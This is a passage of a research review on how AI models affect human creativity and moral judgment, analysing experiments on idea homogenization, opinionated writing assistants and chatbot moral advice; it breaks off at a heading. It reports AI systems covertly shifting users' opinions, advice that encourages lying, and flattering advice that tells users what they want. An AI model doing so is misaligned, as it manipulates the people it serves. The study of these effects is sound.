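If people grow more alike only while they use an AI system, variety should return when they stop. Liu and colleagues followed 61 students for a week and tested them again on day 30. On days 2 to 6, half the students used ChatGPT for two creative tasks a day. Everyone worked without it on days 1, 7 and 30.

When the students used ChatGPT, their ideas scored higher but were more alike. On day 30, the average similarity between ideas was 0.39 among former ChatGPT users and 0.33 in the control group, although the two groups had been almost identical on day 1. Liu and colleagues conclude that the creative advantage disappeared but the similarity remained.

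The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is mixed. Liu and colleagues write that the groups' creative performance didn't differ significantly on days 7 and 30, but their results table shows a significant advantage for former ChatGPT users in the usefulness of their solutions on day 7 and in novelty on day 30. The lasting similarity is striking, but it comes from one small group of students, and the day 30 test used only one object, a sponge.

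Kumar and colleagues ran a larger but much shorter test with 460 people. After three rounds with or without help from GPT-4o, everyone played Snake for a minute and then worked alone to list uses for a new object. People who had seen ready-made ideas did not differ significantly from those who had never had help. People who had instead received general strategies for thinking of ideas, such as substituting or combining parts, later produced ideas that were less original and more alike than those of people who had worked alone throughout.

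This is surprising, because suggesting strategies seems more like teaching than suggesting ideas does. But people can reuse a strategy for both a tire and a shoe, whereas an idea for using a tire doesn't help with a shoe, so people given the same strategies may keep coming up with similar ideas. Neither experiment shows how using a chatbot for creative work affects people over several years.

### Whether different models suggest different ideas

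If homogenization came from everyone using the same chatbot, competition between companies would reduce it. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, tested this by giving the same open-ended prompts to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared answers only between models from different providers released around the same time.

The answers from different providers grew more alike. When the task was to list unusual uses for an object, the average distance between them fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On 100 prompts based on what real users ask for, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The trend was downward in all 1,000 reruns of the analysis with different selections of models, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual ones. But Patel and colleagues collected one answer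 per model per prompt and treated each list of uses as a single text, so some of the larger drop could come from models writing lists in a more similar style.

Terwiesch and colleagues, by contrast, found that newer models produce more diverse ideas than older ones, though still less diverse than people's. The two results are compatible because Patel and colleagues measured how much answers differed between companies' models, while Terwiesch and colleagues measured how much ideas varied within a set. Each company's model could be producing a wider range of ideas than its predecessor, even as the ideas from different companies' models become more alike. A person who asks one chatbot for fifty ideas would then see more variety than before, but would gain less from asking a second chatbot.

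*IDEAFix* (2026) reports that prompting strategies made individual ideas more novel, but different models still produced similar ideas.

### Completions that carry opinions and customs

A writing assistant that finishes people's sentences can influence what they say as well as how they say it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers set up to argue for one side. Independent judges found that these writers' posts leaned toward the assistant's side. The writers' answers to a survey afterward also leaned that way.

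The survey matters because writers might accept a slanted sentence only because it is easier than typing their own. The change in attitudes suggests that some writers came to believe what they had accepted, perhaps because people tend to agree with arguments they have just made. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a similar shift on other public issues in two later experiments with 2,582 people in total. Most participants didn't notice the assistant's bias, and warning them about it didn't prevent the shift. The suggestions also influenced people more as completions than as text they only read.

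The writers in these experiments had asked only for help with writing. The usual measures of reliance would record how much suggested text they accepted, but not the change in their opinions.

Assistants can also shift cultural style even when no one has set them up to do so. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal and colleagues had 118 people from India and the United States write about topics connected to their own culture, with or without AI completions. The completions moved the Indian participants' writing toward American styles and saved the Americans more effort. For example, the assistant suggested pizza to Indians writing about a favorite food and Christmas to those writing about a festival. An Indian writer can easily reject "pizza" but will find it much harder to notice a slight change in how a sentence explains a dish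 to outsiders.

### Remedies

One possible remedy is for writers to think of their own idea before they see the AI's. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) tested a version of this with 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers. Each wrote four metaphors for unpleasant experiences, such as watching a terrible film, in the form "It feels like ____. This is because ____." Some had no help, some first saw five complete suggestions from GPT-4o, and some wrote their own metaphor and then saw AI suggestions for the explanation only.

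The table shows how similar each metaphor was, on average, to the middle of its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

| Help from AI | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| Metaphors and explanations | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| Explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

AI-supplied metaphors made both groups' writing more uniform and removed most of the extra variety that non-native speakers contributed when they worked alone. Writers who came up with their own metaphors kept nearly all of their variety.

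This result is less impressive than it seems, because the AI system did not contribute to the metaphors in the last group. When Dong and Yakura included the explanations in the comparison, that group's writing was also more uniform than that of people who wrote without AI, and no less uniform than that of the group with full suggestions. Writers seem to lose variety only in the part of the work they hand over to AI, so they can choose to hand over the part where variety matters least.

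The remedy of giving people only explanations also has a drawback for individuals. When 351 other people rated the metaphors, native speakers who received only explanations still did better than those without AI. Non-native speakers showed no significant gain on average, although full suggestions had made their metaphors more apt and better explained. They would therefore have little reason to choose explanations alone, even though that option is better for the group. An exception may be those who worked in their own language and had the AI system translate at the end. Their ratings and the variety of the group's metaphors both appeared to benefit, but only 84 people chose to work this way, so the evidence is tentative.

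The same pattern appears in longer writing tasks. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), people wrote stories one day without AI and the next day with it. When people only confirmed the AI system's work, their stories became more alike in genre, with average similarity rising from 0.53 to 0.59. Similarity did not increase significantly when people still took part in developing and outlining the idea.

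In Kumar and colleagues' experiment, strategies that guided people without giving them drafts left their later ideas less original and more alike. The strategies were a fixed list of seven, based on a standard brainstorming technique. A chatbot that asked writers questions about their own stories might do better, because writers would give different answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

Another approach is to vary the suggestions rather than change the writer's habits. Doshi and Hauser's software sent GPT-4 the same one-sentence request for every story on a given topic, which tends to produce similar ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends their experiment with 300 plots written by an AI system in ten different personas. It concludes that the loss of variety may come from giving everyone the same setup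 rather than from a fixed limit of the technology. Terwiesch and colleagues similarly report that they could make AI-generated product ideas almost as diverse as human ones by assigning personas or random constraints, asking the model to reason step by step, or pooling ideas from several companies' models.

Personas worked less well for metaphors. Dong and Yakura had three models imitate each of their writers, using details such as age, education and first language. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had relied on AI for their metaphors. Demographic details evidently don't give a model a particular person's memories. Raising the models' randomness setting helped only up to a point. Beyond it, GPT-4o mini's writing became more varied partly because about one word in seven was gibberish.

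### When one good idea is enough

A company looking for a new product will build only one or two of its ideas, so it may not care whether the rest resemble each other. Terwiesch and colleagues argue that success in this kind of search depends on the quality of the best idea, which depends on the number of ideas, their average quality, and how much their quality varies.

To test this, they compared 200 ideas for products under $50 that business students had proposed in 2021 with 200 that GPT-4 generated in 2023. College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each one. GPT-4 generated 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. Having an AI system rewrite the students' ideas in GPT-4's style made no significant difference to their ratings, so writing style didn't explain GPT-4's advantage.

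GPT-4's ideas were more similar in meaning than the students' ideas, but they varied about as much in quality. For finding one good idea, the relevant variation is in quality. For example, if AI ideas averaged 46 and human ideas 40, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the best of 100 independent ideas would typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average, or 71 for the AI and 65 for the humans.

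Variety still matters if it determines the number of independent ideas. If the 100 AI ideas are only 20 different ideas, each worded several ways, the best will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above average, which gives 65 and removes the advantage. The company can ask for more, since AI ideas cost almost nothing. Terwiesch and colleagues found that going from 100 to 1,000 ideas kept extending the range they covered, almost to the human level, although the AI system still had difficulty reaching some regions that people had explored.

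The argument is weaker for people who take ideas from an AI system and then do the work themselves. Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI ideas made stories better than those the most creative people wrote alone. Dong and Yakura say that AI suggestions raise "the floor of the pool but not its ceiling". Their data are slightly more favorable, since the top tenth of native speakers' metaphors also gained in novelty and surprise, though less than the bottom tenth. For non-native speakers, only the weakest metaphors gained.

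Someone also has to recognize the best idea. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, students with ChatGPT produced better ideas than students without it, but were generally no better at picking their most creative one. A company can survey customers to help it choose, but a writer with a hundred possible endings for the lighthouse story has to rely on their own taste or ask the chatbot which is best.

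One good result is enough only for someone who needs just one. If a thousand founders each ask a chatbot for product ideas and sensibly pick the best from their list, many of them may end up selling the same strap for attaching a water bottle to a backpack and competing for the same customers.

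## AI advice on ethical dilemmas

Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so experiments on AI moral advice mostly measure whether the advice changed people's answers, and can't show whether the new answers were better.

### The switch and the footbridge

Many of these experiments use two versions of the trolley problem, which philosophers have debated since the 1960s. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge onto the track, which will kill him.

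In both dilemmas, sacrificing one person would save five, but most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the man. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, tend to favor the sacrifice in both. Deontologists, who hold that some moral rules apply even when breaking them would do more good, object that pushing the man treats him as a mere tool.

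Experimenters can measure how AI advice influences moral judgments by choosing at random which side the advice supports. They don't need to decide whether utilitarians or deontologists are right.

### ChatGPT's contradictory advice

In December 2022, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it in various wordings whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers on each side and showed one of the six to each of 1,851 US residents, who then judged one of two such dilemmas. Some participants read that the answer came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor.

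In the footbridge dilemma, 63% of participants who read ChatGPT's advice for the sacrifice thought it right to push the man, compared with 25% of those who read its advice against it. When the advice was labeled as coming from a moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. The advice also shifted judgments in the switch dilemma. Krügel and colleagues describe the two sources' influence as almost the same, but in the footbridge dilemma the gap between those advised for and against the sacrifice was 17 points smaller for ChatGPT, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

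These percentages cover only the 767 people (41%) who could later identify who had advised them and what the advice was. The researchers had planned this exclusion in advance, but people who forget advice are probably less likely to have followed it. If the other 59% ignored the advice, ChatGPT's effect across all participants would be about 16 points instead of 38.

Afterward, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. They could be right. If 44% would have approved of pushing the man without advice, ChatGPT could have produced the 63% and 25% approval rates by changing only 19 answers in every 100. The judgments participants thought they would have made on their own are better evidence that they were poor at telling whether the advice had affected them. If they had been able to subtract its influence, these hypothetical judgments would have been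 similar in both groups. But they still leaned toward the advice, and for ChatGPT the difference between the groups was no smaller than in the real judgments. Fewer participants (67%) thought that others would have judged the same way without advice.

The experiment had no group without advice, so its results don't show whether the advice for pushing or the advice against it changed people's judgments. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, asked 111 people in Japan about both dilemmas without giving advice, and 22.5% approved of pushing the man. If Americans are similar, ChatGPT's advice against pushing had almost no effect, and its advice in favor persuaded a large minority to accept pushing when they would otherwise have rejected it.

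But when Ikeda gave advice written by GPT-4 to a further 1,814 people, divided among four tasks, the advice changed judgments about the switch but not the footbridge. Each group had about 113 people, which was enough to detect an effect like the American one, because a gap of 38 points would have been roughly six times its standard error. Ikeda suggests that decisions based on negative emotions are harder to influence, but that doesn't explain why the Americans changed their minds about the footbridge so readily. The experiments differed in country, language and the text of the advice, and it isn't clear which of these mattered.

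Current chatbots are probably less likely to contradict themselves on the trolley problem. According to *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025), ChatGPT now reliably recognizes the problem and doesn't take a side. Everyday dilemmas are harder to recognize, though, and the wording of a question can still affect the answer. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which language models consistently favored inaction and answered "no" more often than "yes". A chatbot might therefore answer "no" both to "Should I report my friend?" and to "Should I keep quiet about my friend?"

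### Advice with and without an argument

Chatbots usually give reasons for their advice, so people might follow it because the reasons are convincing. To test this, Krügel and colleagues ran the footbridge dilemma again in May 2023 with two of the original ChatGPT answers. For some participants, they cut the argument and left only the recommendation. They analyzed the judgments of 1,269 people who had correctly identified the advisor and the advice.

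| Advisor and form of advice | Approved of pushing when advised to | Approved when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |

Including an argument did not significantly affect whether participants followed the advice of either advisor, although they found advice with an argument more plausible. They rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 out of 6 with an argument and 3.29 without. Krügel and colleagues conclude that a moral dilemma is a burden and that people welcome any advice as an easy way out.

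This may underestimate the participants. Even those who read only a recommendation already knew the main argument, as in the laptop experiment by Landes and colleagues. In this case, the argument was that five people would otherwise die.

Krügel and colleagues also suspect that people follow the advice first and justify it afterward. Some participants thought the advice came from ChatGPT, while others thought the same text came from a moral advisor. Among those who followed it, the ChatGPT group gave the advisor less moral authority but found the advice more plausible. On this view, they made up for the chatbot's lack of authority by persuading themselves that its advice was good. A simpler explanation is that people expected less of a chatbot in 2023, so the same text impressed them more.

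### Separate scores for rules and outcomes

A single trolley question can't show why someone would sacrifice one person to save five. They may care a great deal about saving lives, or they may not much mind harming people. Process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski introduced to moral psychology in 2013, uses pairs of dilemmas to separate these two explanations.

In an incongruent dilemma, a harmful act produces a greater good, so moral rules forbid the act but its outcome favors it. In the footbridge dilemma, for example, pushing a man off a bridge stops a trolley from killing five people. In a congruent dilemma, a similar act achieves much less, so the rules and the outcome both count against it. In a congruent version of the footbridge dilemma, the trolley could be one that would only dent a parked car.

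The method assumes that concern for outcomes decides a person's answer with probability U. When it doesn't, a rule against harm decides the answer with probability D, and otherwise the person accepts the harm. The chance of rejecting a congruent harm is then U + (1 − U)D, and the chance of rejecting an incongruent one is (1 − U)D. Subtracting the second from the first leaves U, which gives two formulas:

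U = share of congruent harms rejected − share of incongruent harms rejected

D = share of incongruent harms rejected / (1 − U)

Suppose three people each judge ten dilemmas of each kind:

| Person | Congruent harms rejected | Incongruent harms rejected | Outcome score (U) | Rule score (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Dev | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
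| Elif | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Dev and Elif accept the same number of sacrifices for the greater good. Dev does so mostly because of the outcomes, while Elif cares no more about outcomes than Carla does but is less bothered by harm.

### Chatbots programmed with a moral theory

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used these scores to test whether a chatbot can change people's general moral outlook. The researchers built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one programmed with deontological principles and the other with utilitarian ones.

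In their first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, chosen at random, and then judged it again. The conversations were short, about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. Two weeks later, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

The two groups had nearly identical scores at the start. The table shows how far apart they were afterward, in standard deviations (Cohen's d). In each row, the group whose chatbot favored that way of thinking scored higher.

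| Score | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Outcome-based | 0.98 | 0.73 |

These are large effects. If scores follow bell curves, a random person who had talked to the deontological chatbot would have a higher rule score than a random person from the other group about 74% of the time right afterward and 65% of the time two weeks later. Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and had no significant effect on the other score.

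The utilitarian group's outcome score fell by 0.16 points and the other group's rule score by 0.23. Only the second decline was statistically significant, so Lyu and colleagues suggest that the utilitarian chatbot's influence lasts longer. However, the difference between the two declines is too small to support that claim.

### Whether persistence shows internalization

Lyu and colleagues interpret the effect after two weeks as a sign that participants had internalized the chatbot's arguments and weren't merely complying. The delay makes a passing reaction unlikely, but participants saw the same 20 dilemmas all three times. Someone who had settled on an answer after discussing a case with a chatbot could remember it two weeks later, or repeat it to be consistent, without having adopted any general principle.

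The scores can't rule this out, because copying a chatbot's verdicts without understanding the theory behind them would raise the scores too. Someone who always agreed with a consistently utilitarian chatbot would accept all the incongruent harms and reject all the congruent ones, for an outcome score of 1. Someone who always agreed with a strictly deontological chatbot would reject all 20 harms, for a rule score of 1. The formula for the rule score requires dividing by zero for the first pattern of answers, so the researchers had to exclude people who answered that way (one in this study and four in the next).

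The study also has two smaller limitations. It had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell how much the scores would have changed just because people answered the same questions repeatedly. But they assigned the chatbots at random, so the difference between the groups is still good evidence of influence. In addition, 34 of the 160 people recruited didn't finish all three rounds. If people who disliked their chatbot's arguments were more likely to leave, the results would overstate how persuasive the chatbots were.

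Researchers could better test internalization by giving people new dilemmas after the two weeks. If the chatbot had taught them a principle, they should apply it to cases they had never discussed. Researchers could also present the best arguments for the opposite view and see whether people kept their new view.

### From dilemmas to policies

The second study by Lyu and colleagues used new questions. In it, 274 people in the United States either discussed the dilemmas with one of the chatbots or judged them alone. They then rated 11 proposed policies from 1 to 7 on how much they agreed with each and how likely they were to vote for it. The policies included abortion rights, compulsory organ donation, a ban on most private gun ownership, and the use of torture to interrogate terrorists. The chatbots had not discussed any of these as political issues.

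The chatbots again shifted people's scores in the expected directions. Compared with people who had judged the dilemmas alone, the deontological chatbot's group had higher rule scores (d = 0.77), and the utilitarian chatbot's group had higher outcome scores (d = 0.67). The deontological chatbot also lowered outcome scores (d = −0.75), an effect that was not significant in the first study.

Lyu and colleagues estimate that the deontological chatbot, by raising rule scores, reduced agreement with 10 of the 11 policies by 0.22 to 0.52 points, and reduced willingness to vote for each of the 11. They found no such effects for the utilitarian chatbot. They argue that people who think in terms of rules worry about actively doing wrong, so they prefer to leave things as they are. The mixture of policies supports this, since a general political shift to the left or right wouldn't make people more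 opposed to both gun restrictions and torture.

The estimates need some caution because each is an indirect effect, calculated by multiplying the chatbot's effect on the rule score by the association between the rule score and support for the policy. Random assignment guards against confounding in the chatbot's effect, but other differences between people could explain the association. For example, religious people may score higher on rules and oppose abortion for reasons that a chatbot's arguments about trolleys would not affect. It would also help to describe some policies as existing laws that the government wants to repeal. If people are reluctant to change things, the deontological chatbot should then make them more supportive of keeping those laws.

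The first study tested familiar questions after a delay, and the second tested new policy questions right after the dilemmas. Internalization implies an effect on new questions after a delay, which neither study tested.

### Arguing against someone's first answer

People may be harder for a chatbot to sway if they have already committed to a view. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 people aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 to judge both trolley dilemmas. An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite answer. Participants read the argument aloud and judged the dilemma again.

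| Group | Reversed their judgment on the switch | Reversed it on the footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 23% | 32% |
| Older adults | 39% | 41% |
| Everyone | 32% | 37% |

These figures don't show how many people AI persuaded, because they also include people whose answers were simply unstable. Unlike in the experiments with randomized advice, the AI always argued against the participant's answer, so every reversal counted as persuasion. People answered on a six-point scale, and moving from 3 ("somewhat inappropriate") to 4 ("somewhat appropriate") was enough for a reversal. A group that judged the dilemmas twice with no counterargument would have shown how often people reverse their answers anyway.

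The study also had no human advisor for comparison, as Tamura and colleagues acknowledge, so the same text from a person might have worked just as well. Having to read a rebuttal aloud to an experimenter may also have added some pressure.

Older adults changed their ratings more than younger adults on the switch dilemma, but the overall difference in reversals between the age groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Only 12% of the older adults had used an LLM before, compared with 84% of the younger adults, so unfamiliarity could explain some of the difference. Among older adults judging the footbridge dilemma, those who reversed their judgment scored significantly lower on nine of ten cognitive tests.

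People were also more likely to reverse their judgment if they had found the decision difficult and, in the switch dilemma, if they had been less confident in their first answer. General trust in AI made no significant difference. Ikeda similarly found that people who tend to struggle with decisions were more easily influenced by both AI and experts, while trust in AI was unrelated to influence. People who are unsure have more reason to change their minds when they hear an argument, so being more easily influenced isn't necessarily a weakness.

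### Kidneys, honesty and donations

Unlike trolley problems, choosing which patient should receive a donor kidney is a decision that hospitals have to make. Chan and colleagues studied this choice in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They gave participants random feedback on their decisions and told them it came from an AI system. They found some evidence that the feedback influenced people's judgments, and its effects differed from those of feedback attributed to human experts.

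*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021) reports an experiment in which people could lie for profit after reading advice written by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Advice that encouraged lying greatly increased dishonesty, even among people who knew that an AI had written it. Advice that encouraged honesty had no effect. According to *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Leib and colleagues found that advice promoting dishonesty had this effect whether it came from a human or an AI.

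*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) offers a plausible reason why advice to break a rule affected people's honesty but honest advice did not. Advice to break a rule may let people profit without thinking worse of themselves, and they can feel that the advisor shares the responsibility. They may therefore have used the advice as an excuse for something they already wanted to do. An experiment that tested only honest advice would have wrongly suggested that AI does not affect honesty.

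Maier and colleagues tested a current model, ChatGPT-5.5, in live conversations. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. They gave £25.80 on average after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to another participant, and £30.40 with no advice. None of the differances was statistically significant, but the data don't rule out that ChatGPT reduced donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

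The advice may still have influenced people, because the experimenters didn't control which side the advisor took. When advisors suggested an amount, ChatGPT's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the human advisors' £35.90, so the two groups had little reason to donate different amounts. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave all £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. Recommending that in the conversations might have changed donations more, or participants might have dismissed it as unrealistic. An experiment in which the advisor randomly recommended £10 or £80 would show how easily advice changes people's donations.

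### Stated distrust and measured influence

People often say that they don't trust machines on moral questions. In four studies with 2,604 participants in total, Myers and Everett (2025, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*) found that people trusted AI moral advisors less than human ones. Participants were especially wary of advisors who gave utilitarian advice, whether human or AI, and expected AI to be utilitarian. Even when they agreed with an AI advisor's decision, they expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human advisor.

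Distrust of AI advice on ethical dilemmas doesn't seem to protect people from being influenced by it. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, 189 people read advice on six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to skip a birthday party for a concert. All the advice came from GPT-4o, but some participants were told that a philosopher with a PhD had written it. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the AI. Even so, selfish advice made their answers 13 to 15 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than unselfish advice did, and this effect did not differ significantly between the two sources.

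Among people who thought the advice came from an AI, it made a significant difference on only three of the six dilemmas. Landes and colleagues chose two of those three for their later experiments on absurd advice and advice without reasons, so those results may overstate how much AI advice affects everyday moral judgments.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones, but they still moved their judgments toward the AI's advice, particularly when it was deontological (based on duties or rules).

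People's opinion of AI advice also depends on what researchers ask them to rate. In research by Aharoni and colleagues, people tended to find AI-generated answers to moral questions more virtuous and trustworthy than human ones (described in Dolan, 2024, *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*). Landes and colleagues report that Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that people rated an AI model's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's. In the donation experiment, participants considered ChatGPT much more trustworthy than the human advisors (d = 0.92), but those advisors were other participants, not ethicists.

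These findings are compatible with those of Myers and Everett, since someone may dislike the idea of a machine giving moral advice and still be impressed by a particular answer. Neither attitude reliably predicts whether the advice will influence people. In some experiments, people followed the advice of AI advisors they distrusted, and in the donation experiment they thought highly of an advisor that had no detectable effect on their donations.

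High ratings don't prove that the advice is good. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) applies a stricter test, using dilemmas for which professional philosophers wrote checklists of what a good analysis should cover. Ordinary answers from Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 scored between 68% and 72% against these checklists. When the same models wrote their own checklists, they covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points and often included relevant considerations that the philosophers had left out.

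Models therefore seem to recognize more moral considerations than they mention when asked for advice. But this tests their ability to notice considerations more than their ability to weigh them.

### Telling a good argument from deference

Someone who changes their mind after reading moral advice may have seen the force of an argument or simply deferred to the advisor, and the change in their answer looks the same in both cases. Each of these designs helps to tell the two apart:

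| What the experimenter varies | What a difference would suggest | What could explain no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Which side the advice takes | The advice influenced people, by either route | People ignored it, or some did the opposite |
| The name of the advisor | People defer more to some advisors | They judge the text alone, or defer equally to both |
| Whether the recommendation comes with reasons | The reasons persuade people | They defer, or already know the reasons |
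| Whether the reasons are sensible or absurd | People at least check the reasons | They defer blindly |
| Whether reasons come without a recommendation or not at all | People respond to arguments | The reasons were weak or already familiar |
| Whether people discussed similar cases with an AI before judging a new one alone | They learned something they can apply elsewhere | They deferred, or learned only about the old cases |

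The experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues cover the first four rows. Together, they make it unlikely that people simply follow whichever advisor they trust most, and the results with absurd reasons show that people don't accept everything. The experiments don't settle whether people who read a recommendation without reasons deferred to it or thought of the reasons themselves.

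The fifth design would help most with that, but none of these experiments used it. In the case of the friend with the expense claims, one group could read only "You should report your friend." Another could read only a fact they might not have considered, such as that a junior colleague is under suspicion for the missing money. A third could read both, and a fourth neither. If the recommendation changed people's answers and the fact didn't, that would be strong evidence of deference. If the fact changed their answers and adding the recommendation made no further difference, they were probably responding to the argument.

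## Agreement, reasons and flattery in the choice of an advisor

Moral advisors have no track record to check, so someone deciding whether to report a friend may judge an advisor by whether it agrees with them. Suppose a chatbot recommends talking to the friend first, which the person was already inclined to do. It could give this advice, in the same words, either because it weighed loyalty against fairness much as they would or because it picked up their inclination from the way they told the story.

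### Shared decisions and shared reasons

An advisor can agree with a person's decision but not their reasons, or the other way around. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park and colleagues called agreement on the decision "decision alignment" and agreement on the reasons "reason alignment", and tested which of them people look for. The 121 participants, from the US and the UK, filled in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other. For each dilemma, they compared replies from three AI advisors and chose the advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision.

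In one dilemma, a burned-out person has to choose between going to a close friend's 30th birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The table shows the advisors' replies for a participant who ranked care for friends above achievement in the questionnaire, and how often participants chose each advisor across all eight dilemmas.

| What the advisor shared with the participant | Advice | Reason | Chosen |
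|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | The friend needs support | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | It shows discipline and builds a reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay home | An exhausted guest can't be a warm friend | 40% |

The advisor that shared only the participant's reasons led the others by 8 and 10 percentage points, both statistically significant differences. Park and colleagues suggest that people seek advice partly to consider alternatives, and may like an alternative that is defended with their own values.

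The results have a simpler explanation, because participants never said what they would do. The researchers inferred each "favored" decision from the questionnaire, and people who value friendship highly may still stay home to work. Suppose the inference was right 60% of the time, and participants picked an advisor who recommended what they wanted to do. When the inference was right, two advisors recommended what the participant wanted, so each would get about 30% of all choices. When it was wrong, only the reasons-only advisor did, so it would get the other 40%. These shares almost exactly match the actual results.

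A better test of whether shared reasons matter is to compare the two advisors that recommended the same decision. They differed by only 1.9 points, well within the margin of error. Participants may not have noticed the difference in reasons, since people who checked the replies beforehand rated such pairs only 3.02 out of 5 for how different their reasons were. The researchers also wrote a fourth reply to each dilemma, which shared neither the decision nor the reasons, but didn't show it to participants. Including it, and asking participants for their own decision first, would show whether they wanted a different opinion or just disagreed with the questionnaire.

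About 88% of participants put care for others above achievement and power, so in half the dilemmas the reasons-only advisor usually recommended the more self-interested option for unselfish reasons. For example, it advised taking a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics because the person could push for better conduct from inside. Participants preferred this advisor more strongly in these dilemmas. They may simply have enjoyed hearing that the tempting option was also kind, which is closer to flattery than to a challenge.

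### From asking to delegating

Park and colleagues then asked participants how they would use the same advisors for new tasks. For six tasks, such as apologizing to a friend, giving $1,000 to charity and screening job applicants, participants said which advisor they would consult and which they would let act for them. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice, and chose between writing a reply themselves and letting an advisor draft it. This time they could refuse all three advisors.

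The preference for the reasons-only advisor disappeared on the new tasks, where participants couldn't see what the advisors would recommend. That advisor lost 12.9 points relative to the one that shared both decision and reasons, but no advisor had a reliable lead. This is what one would expect if participants had earlier been choosing the recommendation they liked best.

Refusals rose from 12% for consulting to 27% for drafting and 38% for acting. The consulting and acting figures are the easiest to compare because they come from the same six tasks. People whose questionnaires showed stronger priorities were more reluctant to accept help with drafting. The top third refused it in 41% of choices, compared with 16% for the bottom third. Those with stronger priorities may have felt that they already knew what to say.

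The tasks, such as sending an apology or rejecting an applicant, were hypothetical. The refusals therefore show what people think they would delegate, which may differ from what they delegate when they are busy.

### Advisors with similar values

Other experiments have varied how similar an AI system's values are to the user's. *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman, 2021) found that people trusted artificial agents more if they saw the agents' values as similar to their own. But trust is different from reliance, and similar values can raise one measure of reliance while lowering another.

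Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *How does Value Similarity affect Human Reliance in AI-Assisted Ethical Decision Making?*, gave people dilemmas about who should receive a kidney. Participants got either no recommendations, recommendations from an AI with ethical values similar to their own, or recommendations from an AI with dissimilar values. The AI with dissimilar values had the larger overall effect on decisions, but when participants disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to switch if its values were similar to theirs.

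Both can be true because a dissimilar AI disagrees more often. Suppose someone makes 100 decisions. If a similar AI disagrees with 20 of them and the person switches half the time, it changes 10 decisions. If a dissimilar AI disagrees with 60 and the person switches only a third of the time, it still changes 20.

It seems reasonable for people to take an objection more seriously when it comes from someone who shares their values, because it is more likely to point to something they overlooked. But an AI with similar values will tend to disagree mainly on close calls, where people don't mind switching. The higher switch fraction could therefore reflect closer decisions rather than respect for a like-minded advisor. Narayanan and colleagues report that the effect came from the values the AI displayed in its recommendations, not from participants perceiving it as similar, which fits either explanation.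 An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by having both AIs object to the same decisions.

### How often chatbots side with the user

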